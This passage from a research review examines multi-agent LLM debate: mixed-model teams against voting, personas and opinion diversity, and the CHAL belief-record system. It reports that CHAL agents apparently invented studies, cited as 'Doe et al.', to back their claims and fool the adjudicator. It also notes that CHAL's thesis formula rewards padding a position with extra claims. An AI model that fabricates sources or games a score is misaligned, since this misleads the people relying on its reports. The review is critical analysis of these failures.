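The skeptic probably differed because it was stricter about accepting claims, not because it noticed things the others couldn't. Rewriting the persona prompts also had a limited effect. Ji tried seven sets of rewritten prompts on 120 further claims. The best set corrected seven answers, all on claims where the panel had declined to decide. Another 49 answers stayed wrong under every rewrite.

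### Teams that mix models

Models with different training should share fewer errors than one model playing different characters. To test this, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also ran debates within 80 teams of three different models. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams.

This is weaker evidence for mixing models than it looks, because the two kinds of team start out wrong on different questions. When most agents in a same-model team are wrong, it is usually because the question is hard for that model, so there may be no agent with the right answer. In a mixed team, the majority can also be wrong because two weak models outvote a strong one, and that mistake is easier to fix. The two rates also leave out correct answers that became wrong during the debate. Agents in the study switched from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from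 right to wrong in 4.0%.

The researchers compared each mixed debate with a vote among nine separate answers, three from each of the same models. The votes averaged 89.4% and the debates 88.4%, and a repeat with new questions gave nearly the same gap. The mixed teams corrected many errors by debating, but voting among more separate answers worked at least as well.

Debate's best result came from five-agent teams that used four models, with the weakest one included twice. These teams beat the matching vote by 2.8 points on MMLU, but the study made 20 such comparisons, so the result may be luck.

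### The cost of weaker members

Mixing models usually means combining stronger and weaker ones. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, so the strong agent would do better alone. The vote matches the strong agent when the weaker agents are each right 75% of the time, and it reaches 92.8% when they are each right 80% of the time. If the two weaker agents share mistakes, they must each be right more than 75% of the time for the vote to match the strong agent.

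*Beyond Symmetric Agents* classes a model as strong if it averages at least 85% on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA when working alone, and as weak if it averages less than 60%. The table gives average accuracy for teams of three different models on the four tasks with an answer key.

| Team | Debate | Vote with the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7% | 92.2% |
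| One strong, two weak | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Three weak | 75.6% | 76.7% |

Replacing two strong members with weak ones lowered a debating team's score by 6.3 points. A vote did 1.9 points better than debate on such teams, although each row covers only eight teams and the gap could be chance. In principle, debate should do better here, because the strong agent can explain its answer to the others. A vote can also limit the effect of weak members by giving more weight to models that score higher alone. Across all 80 teams, this raised the vote's lead over debate from 1.0 to 1.35 points. The same weights gave the same lead on new questions.

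Weak models, however, benefit a lot from better teammates. Teams with one strong and two weak members scored almost 12 points higher than teams with three weak ones. Some teams with no strong member also beat their own best model by ten points or more on knowledge questions, and this happened more often when they voted than when they debated.

But anyone who already has the strongest model gains little from mixing it with others. The mixed teams of strong models averaged 93.7% in debate, while three copies of Qwen3.5-27B, the best model available to those teams, averaged 94.5% on the same questions. This comparison somewhat favors Qwen3.5-27B, because it was picked as the best model after its scores were known, but the mixed teams still show no clear advantage.

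Results for particular combinations are hard to predict. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a team that combined Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, while debating copies of Qwen scored 58.8%. A team of Llama and Ministral models scored 62.0%, although debating copies of Llama scored only 39.3% and copies of Ministral 20.7%. But mixed teams did worse than their better member in six of eight tests. Li and colleagues also found that mixed teams of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best same-model team.

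### Whether more voices widen the range of opinions

Diversity is more likely to be useful on contested questions, where an unusual answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) took 100 open-ended questions that users had asked chatbots, such as what is wrong with capitalism, and put them to seven chat models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Another language model extracted the separate opinions from each response, and a program converted them into vectors. Yao then measured the average distance between opinions and grouped similar ones to count distinct categories.

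The personas came in four levels of detail. The simplest named only a job, such as elementary school teacher. The next added a name, age, race, gender and location, the third added facts such as income, religion and politics, and the fullest added a life story of about 150 words. Naming a job produced most of the increase in average distance. Adding the basic demographic details lowered the distance for three of the seven models. Adding the life story raised it modestly. Raising the temperature or asking the model to consider diverse perspectives barely changed the distance.

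Adding more personas was more useful than describing each one in more detail. Going from five personas to twenty barely changed the average distance between opinions, but it brought in new categories. When Yao divided the twenty personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the categories in one group had no close match in another. Some of this difference is noise, since even two random halves of the responses given without personas had about 30% unmatched categories, and smaller groups would probably have more.

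Discussion removed much of this variety. Compared with no personas, the most detailed personas increased the number of categories by 46% when agents answered separately, but by only 15% when five agents discussed the question for three rounds. Telling the agents to look for disagreement did not spread their opinions further. However, the discussions produced different categories from interviews in which each persona answered follow-up questions alone. After allowing for noise, about half of the categories from one format were missing from the other, so using both gives a wider range of categories than using either alone.

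A larger number of categories is evidence of range only, since these measures count an implausible position the same as a well-argued one.

Running agents on different models can spread their opinions out more than personas do alone. In the AI Council, a system from Sela's *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), three agents debate three policy options. Seven evaluators, each told to prioritize a value such as security or simplicity, then read the debate and separately rank the options. The paper uses an index of how concentrated the evaluators' first choices are on one option. When every agent ran on Mistral-7B, the index was 70.9% for a question about child welfare and 46.0% for one about housing. When the seven evaluators ran on seven different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it fell to 46.1% and 22.9%.

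The index is not a share of the vote. It is 0 for a perfectly even split and 100% for unanimity. If m is the number of evaluators who choose the most popular option, the index is

(m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3).

The largest group of evaluators therefore shrank from an average of 5.6 out of seven to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. (The paper's formula rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the values it lists were not calculated that way.) On housing, the most frequent winner also changed. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs with Mistral-7B, but with mixed models it won 12 of 35, behind rent control with 15.

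Mistral-7B was the only model Sela tested in a same-model team, so some of the difference may be peculiar to that model. Some of the new disagreement also came from models that failed to argue from their assigned value. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected that value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of two evaluators assigned to prioritize security on the child welfare question, Gemma2-9B averaged about 0.97, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged about 0.59 and often argued from performance instead. If such an evaluator votes differently, the votes are more spread out, but this isn't evidence that people who care about security could disagree.

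Weighting the evaluators by these ratings didn't reliably help. It lowered concentration to 40.8% on child welfare but raised it to 26.6% on housing, because the two highest-rated values there usually favored the same option. Preserving disagreement can therefore conflict with rewarding faithful reasoning, much as diversity conflicts with ability in teams that answer questions with known correct answers.

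### Roles that produce no disagreement

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models*, separated the effect of giving an agent a role from the effect of using a different model. In their simulation, CoevolveSim, 48 agents in a network judge medical statements, such as the true claim that terbutaline treats asthma. Over ten rounds, each agent sees its neighbors' roles and how many of them agree, disagree or are unsure, but no arguments.

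The researchers first gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B random roles such as mathematician or chemist. They then brought in 14 specialist models from the Llama 3 family that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on subjects such as medicine, chemistry and programming. They defined consensus as the share of agents with the most common view. Consensus rose by 0.03 to 0.04 over a run when copies of one model had different roles, and by 0.17 to 0.19 when the group included specialists. In the abstract of an earlier version with half as many runs, Savcisens and colleagues reported that specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus.

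In 65% of the runs with roles alone, all the agents agreed before they saw anyone else's view, so consensus had no room to rise. Groups with specialists started at about 0.70 and never reached the level of the groups that had only roles, so their larger rise does not mean that they were better at reaching agreement. The starting points are more informative than the shifts, because they show that giving one model many roles often produced no initial disagreement, while different training produced a good deal.

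Giving agents different roles made their beliefs move about twice as much per round as when all agents had the same role, though the beliefs often moved back. Matching a specialist's role to its training, such as having the mathematics model play a mathematician, made no detectable difference. All of these models have 8 billion parameters. The study measures agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the specialists' disagreement was useful.

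### Personas that fade or never take hold

Agents given different personas may still end up with similar positions. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had pairs of Llama-3.2-3B agents debate 362 topics from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. One agent played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist. The average cosine similarity of their final positions was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, although nobody had told them to agree.

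Two texts about the same topic can be similar while taking opposite sides, so a similarity of 0.88 doesn't mean that the agents agreed 88% of the time. The arguments were most varied in the first round and then narrowed, which is better evidence of convergence. In a second experiment, Reza had pairs of agents on gpt-oss-20B play contrarians. With a neutral moderator, their final positions were much more scattered, but a moderator told to build consensus brought them closer. A persona that requires disagreement may therefore be better at keeping agents from converging, although the change of model could also explain the difference.

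An agent can also ignore its persona from the start. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had agents draft constitutions for a community of AI agents. They tested six models over 40 sessions, with a single model playing all the characters in each session. Half of the sessions included the Hegemon, an authoritarian character meant to oppose the rest. The Hegemon voted against 93.9% of provisions when played by GLM-4.5-Air, but voted for every provision when played by Mistral Small 3.2 or Elephant Alpha.

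Conformity can't explain these two failures, because the Hegemon's opening proposals, which the agent wrote before seeing anyone else's, already read like those of the cooperative characters. This was true in every session with a Hegemon, though there were only four on Mistral and two on Elephant.

Even the Hegemons that opposed the other agents had no measurable effect on the themes of the finished constitutions. When the Hegemon was present, six agents voted, and one dissenting vote could not defeat a provision. The choice of model had a much larger effect. GLM-4.5-Air devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while GPT-OSS-120B devoted 12%. All six models also repeatedly included a common core of protections, perhaps because they drew on the same legal concepts.

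Researchers can easily check for this kind of failure by comparing the agents' first answers, before they debate. If an adversary already agrees with everyone then, more rounds of debate won't create opposition.

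## How one system gives debating agents structured beliefs

A persona prompt can give an agent a starting view, but it doesn't track the agent's commitments during the debate. An agent can concede a premise in one round and rely on it again in the next. Giovannelli and Kent try to prevent this with CHAL (Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language), a system they published in May 2026 and revised that October. Each agent in CHAL keeps an explicit record of its beliefs. Other agents attack particular entries, an adjudicator decides who won each exchange, and the agent must then edit its record to reflect the decision.

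CHAL is relevant to both hypotheses about what improves debate, because its agents have structured beliefs and one of its experiments compares two agents with three. All the experiments use o4-mini, a small and now dated reasoning model from OpenAI, for both the debaters and the adjudicator.

### What the record contains

The examples in the table come from the opening record of an agent playing an Empiricist, someone who holds that knowledge requires evidence from the senses or experiments. The debate is about whether free will exists. The agent defends compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if prior causes determine what they do. It rejects libertarian free will, the ability to make choices that prior causes don't fully determine.

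| Entry | Example from the Empiricist's record | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Reason-responsiveness" means that decisions change in response to reasons | 0.80 |
| Assumption | Mental events depend on physical brain states | 0.90 |
| Evidence | Brain scans predict decisions up to 10 seconds before people are aware of them | 0.75 |
| Claim | People respond to reasons and act without coercion, so they have compatibilist free will | 0.70 |
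| Thesis | Free will exists in the compatibilist sense but not in the libertarian one | 0.50 |
| Counterposition | Unconscious biases drive many decisions | none |
| Uncertainty | Could better brain measurements reveal undetermined choices? | none |

Strengths run from 0 to 1, and Giovannelli and Kent interpret them as probabilities. The agent chooses the strength of each definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim, while a formula sets the strength of the thesis.

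The record also shows which entries depend on which. Definitions support assumptions and evidence, these support claims, and claims support the thesis or other claims. Counterpositions are the best arguments the agent knows against its own view, and each comes with the agent's reply and a rating of how good that reply is. Opponents can see these ratings and the list of uncertainties, and use them to choose what to attack.

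For every claim, the agent must write out the steps from premises to conclusion and give at least one prediction that could prove the claim wrong. Nobody checks whether the prediction is a hard test of the claim. For example, the Empiricist's claim about reasons would fail only if more than 95% of choices stayed the same when people were given new reasons, so it would survive if just 6% changed.

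### No stronger than the weakest support

CHAL's central rule is that no entry can be stronger than its weakest support:

strength of an entry ≤ lowest strength among its active supports.

A program enforces the rule after every edit, so a successful attack on a definition can weaken everything that depends on it. If the definition of reason-responsiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.40, neither the evidence that uses the term nor the claim that people respond to reasons could be stronger than 0.40.

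The rule suits an argument that needs all its premises, because such an argument is never more secure than its least certain premise, though it can be much less secure. If four independent premises each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that all are true is only 0.24, but the rule still allows a strength of 0.7. In the Empiricist's opening record, each of the three claims is exactly as strong as its weakest support, which is the most the rule allows.

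The rule is too strict when the supports are separate reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose two witnesses, each right 70% of the time, independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Their answer has a 0.84 probability of being right, but the rule would cap it at 0.7. Adding a third witness with a strength of 0.4 would lower the cap to 0.4, even if that witness agreed with the others, so an agent has a reason to leave weak evidence out of its record.

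Withdrawn entries cause another problem, because the rule ignores them. Suppose a claim rests on an assumption and a piece of evidence, both at 0.75. If an objection weakens the assumption to 0.40, the claim can be no stronger than 0.40. But if the agent withdraws the assumption altogether, the rule lets the claim stay at 0.75 on the evidence alone. As written, the rule punishes a claim more for a doubtful premise than for an abandoned one. (If a claim loses all its supports, a separate limit applies.)

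### From challenge to revision

Before the first round, each agent reads the shared rules and its persona and writes its opening record. Each round then has four steps.

1. **Challenge.** Every agent attacks entries in every other agent's record, with up to five challenges per opponent in the experiments. A challenge can dispute a premise, dispute a conclusion directly, or dispute the step from one to the other.
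2. **Rebuttal.** The defender refutes the challenge, concedes it or leaves the question open.
3. **Adjudication.** A separate agent, which doesn't know the personas, scores both sides from 0 to 1 on logic, ethics or both. If one side leads by at least a set margin (0.15 in the published examples), it wins the exchange. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.
4. **Revision.** The agents edit their records to reflect the verdicts, then look for further improvements.

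In one debate, two agents argued about the readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity before a movement. The Supernaturalist, whose persona treats faith and reason as complementary sources of knowledge, argued that this signal is random noise and doesn't start a decision. The Empiricist challenged this by asking why noise in the brain would mean that choices are undetermined. The Supernaturalist replied that if the signal doesn't settle the decision, a person can still consciously intervene. The adjudicator gave the challenge 0.8 for logic and the reply 0.3, because some other process could still determine the choice.

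A defender that loses an exchange like this must weaken at least one entry and add the objection to its counterpositions. It can't yet mark the objection as fully answered. If the defender wins, the strength of the entry under attack rises by 0.02, up to 0.15 above its original value. An unresolved exchange adds an uncertainty to the record.

An agent makes these changes through small edits, each adding one entry or changing an existing one. Giovannelli and Kent take this approach from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The theory requires a rational agent to accept new information while giving up as little as possible of what it already believed. Small edits also let a reader trace how a position changed.

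In the final part of the revision step, the agent can add new entries, answer old objections and withdraw weak claims. It can't choose to raise the strength of an existing entry, which increases only when the entry survives a challenge.

Surviving a challenge is only modest evidence that an entry is true, since the opponent may have missed the best objection. The reward also goes to the entries that support the challenged one. In the Empiricist's record, the definition that makes mental events fully dependent on the brain rose from 0.90 to 1.00 over five rounds. On CHAL's scale, 1.00 means "established beyond reasonable dispute", yet the agent still describes the definition as philosophically contested in the note beside it.

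### What thesis strength measures

Each agent tries to maximize the strength of its thesis. If the agent has n active claims with strengths s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

thesis strength = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n × nᵖ/(nᵖ + 1).

The first part is the average strength of the claims. The second part rewards breadth, because it rises from 1/2 with one claim towards 1 with many. The setting p controls how quickly it rises. At the default of p = 1, the two factors of n cancel, leaving

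thesis strength = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/(n + 1).

This is the average strength the claims would have if the record contained one more claim of strength zero. The Empiricist's opening claims have strengths of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, so its thesis starts at 2.0/4 = 0.50.

Adding claims dilutes the effect of the imaginary zero. If S is the current thesis strength and an agent adds a claim of strength x, the new thesis strength is

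((n + 1)S + x)/(n + 2).

This is a weighted average of S and x, so any new claim stronger than the current thesis raises the thesis's strength. Three claims at 0.7 give a thesis strength of 2.1/4 = 0.525, and a fourth at 0.7 raises it to 2.8/5 = 0.56. A fourth claim at only 0.55 would also raise it, to 0.53, even though the average claim strength would fall from 0.70 to 0.66. Likewise, withdrawing any claim weaker than the thesis makes the thesis stronger.

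So the formula combines credibility and breadth. Breadth can help on a contested question, because a position that rests on several separate arguments can survive the loss of one. But the formula doesn't check that the claims are separate. An agent with one claim at 0.7 has a thesis strength of 0.35. Splitting that claim into two, each at 0.7, would raise the thesis strength to 0.47 without adding a reason for the thesis.

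The result is also hard to interpret as a probability. The Empiricist's thesis combines all of its claims, so each added claim should make the thesis less likely to be true. If the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the probability that all are true is 0.34 for three claims and 0.24 for four. The formula's result instead rises as claims are added.

CHAL's prompts also show agents how to raise the number. Before an agent reviews its record, the prompt includes estimates of the gain from strengthening its claims, adding a claim of average strength, adding a stronger one, or withdrawing the weakest. Giovannelli and Kent call this gradient-informed revision, since a gradient measures how fast a quantity changes as its inputs change. With three claims at 0.7, adding a fourth at 0.7 raises the thesis by 0.035. Successfully defending an existing claim raises that claim by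 at most 0.02 and the thesis by at most 0.005, so adding the new claim raises the thesis at least as much as seven successful defenses. However, the new claim also gives opponents another target in later rounds.

The published averages suggest that breadth affects the results. In debates judged on ethics alone, the Empiricist's active claims increased from 3 to an average of 5.5. Its thesis rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52, even though the formula implies that its average claim weakened from 0.67 to roughly 0.61. In a debate about genetic modification, a Constructivist's thesis fell from 0.50 to 0.34 and then recovered to 0.46, mainly because the agent introduced a new claim and gave it a strength of 0.85.

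*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives good reason to distrust strengths that models assign to themselves. Debaters in the study estimated their chances of winning. Their average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3% during debates between different models, and from 64.1% to 75.2% when a model debated a copy of itself. Only one side can win, so the average should have stayed near 50%.

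CHAL seems to prevent this kind of escalation, since thesis strengths in its main experiments mostly fell or stayed about the same. Much of that result comes from the rules, which force losers to weaken entries and stop agents from raising the strength of their own. Lower strengths aren't necessarily more accurate, and agents still choose the strength of everything they add.

### The adjudicator's values decide the winner

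In the first experiment, an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debated free will for five rounds under three kinds of adjudicator. The first judged only logic, using a mixture of deductive validity, informal reasoning and Bayesian probability. The second judged only ethics, using Kant's principles of duty and respect for persons. The third gave logic and ethics equal weight. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates in each setting.

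An agent gains 1 point for a successful challenge or defense. It loses 1 point for a failed defense and half a point for a failed challenge. If an exchange is unresolved, the defender gains a quarter of a point. The agent with the higher average score wins.

| Adjudicator | Empiricist's wins | Supernaturalist's wins | Unresolved exchanges | Final thesis strength (Empiricist / Supernaturalist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
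| Logic | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.8% | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| Logic and ethics | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11.8% | 0.49 / 0.37 |
| Ethics | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 73.2% | 0.52 / 0.52 |

(The wins in the last row add up to eleven, probably because a tie counted for both agents.)

Changing the adjudicator from logic to ethics reverses the winner, and the gaps in average score are too large to be due to chance. But the reversal follows almost directly from the switch to ethics. Kantian ethics treats free choice as a basis of moral agency, so the adjudicator favors the agent that defends free choice. In one exchange, it gave the Empiricist 0.1 for ethics on the grounds that denying libertarian free will fails to respect people as autonomous, without considering whether the neuroscience was right. The experiment confirms that the adjudicator follows its instructions, but provides little evidence about whether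 the arguments improved.

The ethics result also depends on only about 13 of the 50 exchanges in a typical debate. The adjudicator left the rest undecided because most challenges concerned evidence or logic, where it found no ethical difference between the sides. The ethics result puts one side ahead, but the other measure of success shows a tie, with both theses finishing at 0.52.

When ethics and logic have equal weight, ethical concerns can override a logical argument. In one exchange, the Supernaturalist objected that brain signals that predict a choice don't necessarily cause it. The Empiricist cited experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the brain changed people's decisions. The adjudicator accepted that this answered the objection, but still ruled for the Supernaturalist on the grounds that the Empiricist's position undermined human autonomy.

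Giovannelli and Kent attribute the large share of successful challenges in this setting to ethics, which they say gives agents another way to attack determinism. That should have helped the Supernaturalist, but its challenges succeeded 49% of the time with or without ethics, while the Empiricist's success rate rose from 68% to 79%. Something else must account for the increase, possibly chance variation between small sets of debates.

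The adjudicator may also be inconsistent. In two debates judged on ethics, the Empiricist raised nearly the same objection, that many theories and legal systems hold people responsible even if determinism is true. The Supernaturalist gave nearly the same reply, that people truly deserve praise or blame only if they could have acted differently. The adjudicator scored one debate 0.8 to 0.3 in favor of the Supernaturalist and the other 0.8 to 0.3 in favor of the Empiricist. Giovannelli and Kent attribute this to a real tension within Kantian ethics. That is possible, but a model whose answers vary between runs would produce the same pattern. Submitting one exchange to the adjudicator many times would help separate the two explanations.

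All ten debates in each setting also started from the same pair of opening records. The runs therefore show how much a debate can vary from one starting point, but not whether the results would hold for other Empiricists and Supernaturalists or for other models. The public code repository, GdKent's *CHAL*, supports models from six providers, so other researchers could test whether the results hold more widely.

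### From two agents to three

CHAL includes twelve personas. To see whether they lead to different beliefs, Giovannelli and Kent generated ten opening records on free will for each persona and converted them into vectors. On a two-dimensional map, most personas formed separate clusters. The Empiricist, Bayesian, Skeptic and Nihilist overlapped, while the Phenomenologist, who treats first-person experience as a source of knowledge, was among the most isolated. But the map partly reflects wording, so records that are far apart on it may still make similar arguments.

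The experiment on team size added a Phenomenologist to the Empiricist and Supernaturalist and used the adjudicator that weighs logic and ethics equally. Each setting again had ten debates. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per debate | about 50 | about 150 |
| Challenges against each agent | about 25 | about 50 |
| Tokens written per debate | 267,000 | 658,000 |
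| Empiricist's final thesis strength | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.03 |
| Supernaturalist's final thesis strength | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.08 |
| Phenomenologist's final thesis strength | – | 0.42 ± 0.05 |

Giovannelli and Kent report that with three agents, each agent's final beliefs formed a tighter cluster on the map and the clusters moved closer together. They conclude that a more diverse council refines the beliefs of all its members, because the Phenomenologist attacks the other two agents from a new angle.

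The thesis strengths don't show the same tightening. The Empiricist's interval stayed the same width, and the Supernaturalist's more than doubled. The map is also a poor measure of spread. It reduces vectors of 7,691 numbers to two dimensions using UMAP, a method that is designed to keep similar records close together but can distort how tightly a group clusters. The paper gives no measure of spread in the original vectors.

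Even if the clusters really are tighter, the cause could be how the vectors are built. Half of their text components are averages over an agent's counterpositions or uncertainties, and records from three-agent debates contain many more of both. The Empiricist finished with an average of 29 counterpositions instead of 15, and the Supernaturalist with 35 instead of 19. An average of many texts tends to vary less from run to run than an average of a few, so the clusters could shrink even if the agents' views were just as varied.

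The experiment also changes several things at once. Adding the Phenomenologist triples the number of exchanges, doubles the number of challenges each agent faces and brings in a new persona. Two agents might produce the same result if they debated for ten rounds instead of five, so a fair test should hold the number of challenges constant.

More criticism may have lowered the thesis strengths by exposing weaknesses that two agents missed, or merely by triggering more mandatory reductions, since defenders won 19.7% of exchanges, down from 24.5%. The Supernaturalist's thesis was weaker mainly because the formula depends on the number of claims, and the Supernaturalist finished with 2.3 active claims instead of 4.4. Its average claim had a strength of about 0.45 in both settings.

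The paper gives inconsistent counts of the Empiricist's wins in the two-agent debates. Its discussion of this experiment gives nine wins out of ten, but the results table and an earlier discussion of the same debates give ten. With three agents, the Empiricist won nine of ten debates. The Phenomenologist won only the remaining one, although it had the strongest final thesis on average.

Some individual exchanges are better evidence that a third agent can help. In one, the Phenomenologist cited experiments in which people report feeling in control of their actions, and the Empiricist objected that people might construct the feeling afterwards. The Phenomenologist replied that the experiments ask for immediate descriptions and that many laboratories had replicated the reports. The adjudicator sided with the Empiricist, because a result can be repeatable without being a true account of experience.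 Giovannelli and Kent plausibly suggest that this distinction would not have come up between the original two agents. But they don't count how many new objections the third agent introduced, which would measure its contribution better than the size of a cluster.

Larger councils would be expensive. A two-agent debate already costs about $2 with o4-mini, and every agent challenges every other. With N agents, R rounds and up to S challenges per opponent, a debate has up to R × S × N × (N − 1) exchanges. With five rounds and five challenges per opponent, ten agents could have up to 2,250 exchanges, 45 times as many as two agents.

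### Studies that the agents appear to have invented

Giovannelli and Kent publish the complete record from before and after a debate for one agent, the Empiricist, whose debate was judged on logic. The agent withdrew two of its three original claims, including the claim that neuroscience counts against libertarian free will. That claim had treated the failure to detect undetermined choices as evidence that there are none. The agent also narrowed its claim about responding to reasons so that it no longer covered addiction and compulsive disorders. These revisions are justified, and the record shows which objections led to them.

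The agent also added two claims and ten pieces of evidence. Its thesis strength fell from 0.50 to 0.37, which Giovannelli and Kent present as a sign of greater intellectual honesty. But nine of the ten new pieces of evidence cite sources such as "Doe et al. (2023)", "Doe & Roe (2024)", "Smith et al. (2022)" and "Lee & Kim (2024)", with no titles or journals. "Doe" is a traditional placeholder name, and the studies look invented. No stage of CHAL looks up sources, so the only check on a made-up study is an opponent's skepticism.

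These nine entries finished with strengths between 0.70 and 0.80, about the same as the record's two real and much-discussed studies of brain activity before decisions. The nine entries also support the agent's final position. One new claim, that the experience of free choice influences behavior, rests on two assumptions and four of these apparently invented studies. When an opponent objected that brain stimulation might change behavior directly, the agent added a study that supposedly ruled this out, and it could answer any empirical objection the same way.

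In this case, the invented answer would not meet the objection even if it were true. The record describes a study in which one kind of stimulation changed people's sense of choosing without changing their behavior, while another changed their behavior without changing that sense. Such a study would suggest that the experience and the behavior can change independently, which counts against the claim. Yet the record lists it as support, with a strength of 0.72, and marks the objection as fully answered.

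The adjudicator can also be fooled. In another debate, the Supernaturalist asked how the Empiricist knew that unexplained variation in brain data was measurement error rather than evidence of undetermined choices. The Empiricist described the statistical methods of "Doe et al. (2024)". The adjudicator called this a strong reply and gave it 0.8 for logic, compared with 0.6 for the challenge. The exchange ended unresolved only because the Empiricist scored lower on ethics.

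A belief record makes such problems easier to find than an ordinary transcript does, because a reader can trace the support for a claim back to a suspicious source. But the structure can also make weak material look well supported, since every entry has a strength, a justification and a list of links. Requiring agents to retrieve real sources would help more than adding another rule about strengths.

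### The case for debate on contested questions

Giovannelli and Kent base their case for debating contested questions partly on the martingale argument and on the finding that debate often fails to beat voting on questions with an answer key. They use "truth" to mean the most defensible position an agent can reach, and they expect a position to become more defensible as the agent revises it in response to objections.

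Their demonstration on the question "Should AI have rights?" shows how this could work. A Panpsychist, who treats consciousness as a basic feature of reality, argued that any being with subjective experience deserves moral consideration and that AI systems probably have such experience. The second claim relied on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to a measure of how a system integrates information. A Skeptic pointed out that nobody had validated the measure for digital systems, and the Panpsychist conceded. After this one objection, the claims that depended on the theory fell to 0.10 while the claim about moral consideration stayed at 0.80, so the record showed which part of the position had failed.

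Revision can also erase a position. In debates judged on logic, the Supernaturalist usually replaced its claims about a non-physical soul with arguments from neuroscience. Giovannelli and Kent say it was "philosophically unrecognizable" by the end. This is progress if the original arguments were bad, but the adjudicator demanded empirical support for metaphysical claims, and a debate under that standard may remove positions that philosophers would still want to consider.

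CHAL's experiments don't test the hypothesis that structured beliefs improve debate, because none compares agents that keep belief records with agents that debate in ordinary text. They also don't show that debate succeeds on contested questions, and we can't infer that from its failure to beat voting on arithmetic or medical ones. No one outside the system rated the quality of the arguments. An o4-mini adjudicator assigned the scores, o4-mini agents and CHAL's own rules determined the strengths, and the maps were made from the text those agents wrote. The records do give human reviewers something specific to assess.

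Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge mostly practical limits. Besides the cost, smaller models may struggle to produce records in the required format, and each failed attempt requires another call to the model. They also note that CHAL's agents can only argue against each other, and suggest adding a mode in which agents work together to resolve a disagreement. This might suit a question like free will better than a contest in which each agent tries to strengthen its own thesis.

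## Other ways of storing and updating an agent's beliefs

CHAL combines so many features that it is hard to tell what each one contributes. Other researchers have built simpler and more formal belief structures, and tested some of their effects separately.

Giving an agent's beliefs an explicit structure can have three benefits, which are easy to confuse. It can make changes of mind traceable, meaning that a reader can find the argument that caused each change. It can make the agent consistent, meaning that its messages match its recorded beliefs and similar arguments change those beliefs by similar amounts. It can also improve quality, meaning that answers become more accurate or arguments sounder.

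Traceability and consistency don't guarantee quality. In CHAL, a reader could trace a claim back to studies that the agent had apparently invented.

### Belief boxes

The simplest structure is a list of beliefs in the agent's prompt, which *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) calls a belief box. Each entry is a sentence with a strength from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The prompt also specifies how open-minded the agent should be, from 1 to 5. At set points, such as the end of each round, the model rates its belief again based on the debate so far.

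The paper describes this revision with an equation:

new strength = old strength + λ × a,

where a is the push from an argument and λ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's open-mindedness. If λ is 0.5, an argument with a push of −4 lowers a belief from 5 to 3. But no program calculates this. The prompt simply asks the model for a new number, so the equation describes what the agent should do and doesn't control what it does.

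Bilgin and colleagues tested teams whose agents all ran on the same model, which was Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 (a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft) or GPT-4o-mini. They used 100 MMLU questions and 46 cases from professional ethics, such as whether someone who sells an insurance policy has acted in bad faith. In the ethics cases, they counted as correct the side that had won an earlier argument.

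Agents instructed to be more open-minded changed their beliefs more often after reading a counterargument, whether or not it favored the correct side. There is no sign that the instruction helps agents recognize a good argument.

The contents of an agent's belief box also affected how persuasive it was. In four-round debates on the ethics cases, one agent tried to talk another out of the wrong position. With all three models, the persuading agent was more persuasive when its box contained the correct position at strength 5 than at strength 1. When its box contained the wrong position, a stronger belief made it less persuasive, except with Phi-4. Agents seem to argue better for what their boxes contain, which makes them more consistent. However, agents with empty boxes were less persuasive than agents with weak beliefs on Llama and more persuasive on Phi-4, so a belief box doesn't reliably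 make an agent more persuasive.

To test peer pressure, the researchers gave one agent the correct position and had it debate one to four agents that all held the same wrong one. Every agent started with a belief strength of 5 and the highest open-mindedness. The table shows how often the first agent abandoned the correct position.

| Questions | Opponents | Llama 3.3 | Phi-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
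| MMLU | 1 | 18.4% | 18.0% | 3.2% |
| MMLU | 3 | 15.0% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| Ethics | 1 | 15.2% | 35.2% | 0.0% |
| Ethics | 2 | 9.1% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Ethics | 3 | 10.9% | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| Ethics | 4 | 8.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% |

Only Phi-4's results on the ethics cases clearly fit Bilgin and colleagues' conclusion that larger groups have more influence. On MMLU, three opponents persuaded fewer agents than a single opponent did, with every model.

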